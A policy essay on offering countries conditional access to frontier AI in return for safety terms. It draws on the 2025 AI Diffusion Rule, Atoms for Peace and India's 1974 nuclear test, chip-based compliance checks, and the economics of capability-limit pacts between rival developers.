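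In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms of access with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule controlled the weights of the most capable closed models and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes faced near-total restriction, and all other countries could import computing power only up to a cap.

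The rule also offered approved data-centre operators a simpler route to advanced chips. Gomes traces this to a 2007 programme that let approved buyers, at first in China, get certain sensitive goods without a licence for each shipment. In return, they accepted monitoring and limits on use. The United States has therefore offered conditional access even to a rival.

The middle tier was the rule's weak point. A cap on chips limits a country's capacity to build, but it also signals to friendly governments that the United States does not fully trust them. Several allies in that tier objected strongly. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so nobody knows whether these countries would have accepted the terms or looked for other suppliers.

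The reversal made later offers less credible, because a government that had planned around the January rule had to start again four months later. Chatham House describes the policy that followed as erratic. The administration allowed sales of some advanced chips with a 25% tariff, while members of Congress pushed a bill that would require companies to verify where their chips were.

### Atoms for Peace and India's 1974 test

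The best-known precedent for conditional access is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and research, and an international agency would guard against military use. Congress relaxed the McMahon Act in 1954 so that Americans could supply reactors and training abroad, and governments founded the IAEA in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later formalized the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology and pursue disarmament.

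The main objection is that civilian help can be put to military use. India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The United States had provided heavy water for the reactor. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. Neither agreement let international inspectors check the reactor.

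India might have produced the plutonium eventually without CIRUS, but probably years later. It did not start up Dhruva, a larger research reactor of its own design, until 1985. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that civilian nuclear help generally made countries more likely to seek weapons. Other scholars disagree, and most countries that received help never built a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues think most states accept the treaty because they know they are too far behind to make racing worthwhile.

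For AI, the case is a stronger warning about sharing weights than about sharing access to a running model. A developer that hands over weights is like Canada, which gave India a machine it could use as it liked. API access is more like selling electricity from a reactor that the supplier still controls, because the supplier can see roughly how much the customer uses and can cut it off. Distillation is a partial exception, since a customer that has been cut off still has the model's answers and can train another model on them.

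Inspecting AI would also be harder. Gomes explains that IAEA inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. The accounts help inspectors notice when a country diverts plutonium because some of it will be missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

### What would make an outsider join

An outsider will accept safety terms only if it expects to be better off than on its own. In June 2026, five days after the US order against Anthropic, researchers at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on whether the United States could offer assured frontier access in return for safety commitments. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* gives three reasons why such a deal would be difficult: other countries often do not trust American promises, many have little to bargain with, and many care more about jobs and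 dependence than about catastrophic risks. It adds that international reaction to the June order focused on the American "kill switch" rather than on what the models could do.

Some countries have leverage, such as critical minerals, cheap energy or a large market. But a country may be able to use it only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere. Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, recommends that smaller countries negotiate as regional groups to gain bargaining power and share the cost of infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates had enough to offer to negotiate alone. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The deal suggests that a rich country will accept strict terms for enough computing power. But its best-known terms are aimed more at helping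 the United States compete with China than at making Emirati models safe.

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines when a leader and a laggard could agree to avoid a race. Under the deal, the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research, and the leader keeps sharing other discoveries with it. This sharing keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. With a simple payment instead, the leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead. When the rewards for winning are very high, the deal works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, because a laggard that is very close would rather try to win and a leader that is very far ahead has little to fear. China might fall within that range, but most middle powers are probably too far behind to make such a deal.

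Gomes proposes building the terms of access into the chips. New chips would keep tamper-resistant records of large training runs, restrict the most capable models to approved installations and check in regularly with an oversight body. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some functions. An international agency modelled partly on the IAEA would set the rules, and countries with few chips would get subsidised equipment and a share in regional bodies that verify compliance.

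A country that cannot buy enough chips would have good reason to join this scheme. China would have less reason, because it is developing its own chips. It might also suspect a hidden off switch, as Pakistani officials did when they considered American locks for their nuclear weapons. Gomes acknowledges that a remote off switch could deter even allies. He suggests that no single government should be able to trigger it, which would help if outsiders held some of the votes. The scheme would take years to have much effect, since older chips would keep working without the controls.

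Woodward and Rogoyski ask much less of outsiders. They advise each country to use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to store the weights of an open model it can run itself. A country can start without anyone's permission, and it would have less reason to train a frontier model. It would still need substantial hardware, since the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. The drawback for total risk is that more organisations would hold models whose safeguards they can remove. The guarantees Woodward and Rogoyski propose are mostly promises by the supplier, with few safety duties for the customer. Outsiders could easily accept these terms, but a supplier worried about misuse would want something in return.

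Under a pact on capability limits, AI companies would agree on how capable their own models may become. A company could exceed a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

Developers well below the limit would give up nothing at first and could catch up while the leaders waited. That makes the pact attractive to followers but risky for the leaders unless it binds the followers too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of competing AI firms, finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot reliably see whether others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to quit.

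The pact would therefore need a measure that rivals can check. One candidate is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can calculate the perplexity of an open-weight model, but they would need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. Perplexity would also miss some progress, because a model can become more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, without its perplexity improving.

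Excluded developers would also want a say in who judges whether their safeguards are adequate. A Chinese company is unlikely to let an American rival or the US Commerce Department decide when it may release a model. It already has little access to American chips and models, so it would lose little by refusing, and the US government would probably have to offer some access to one or the other to get it to agree.
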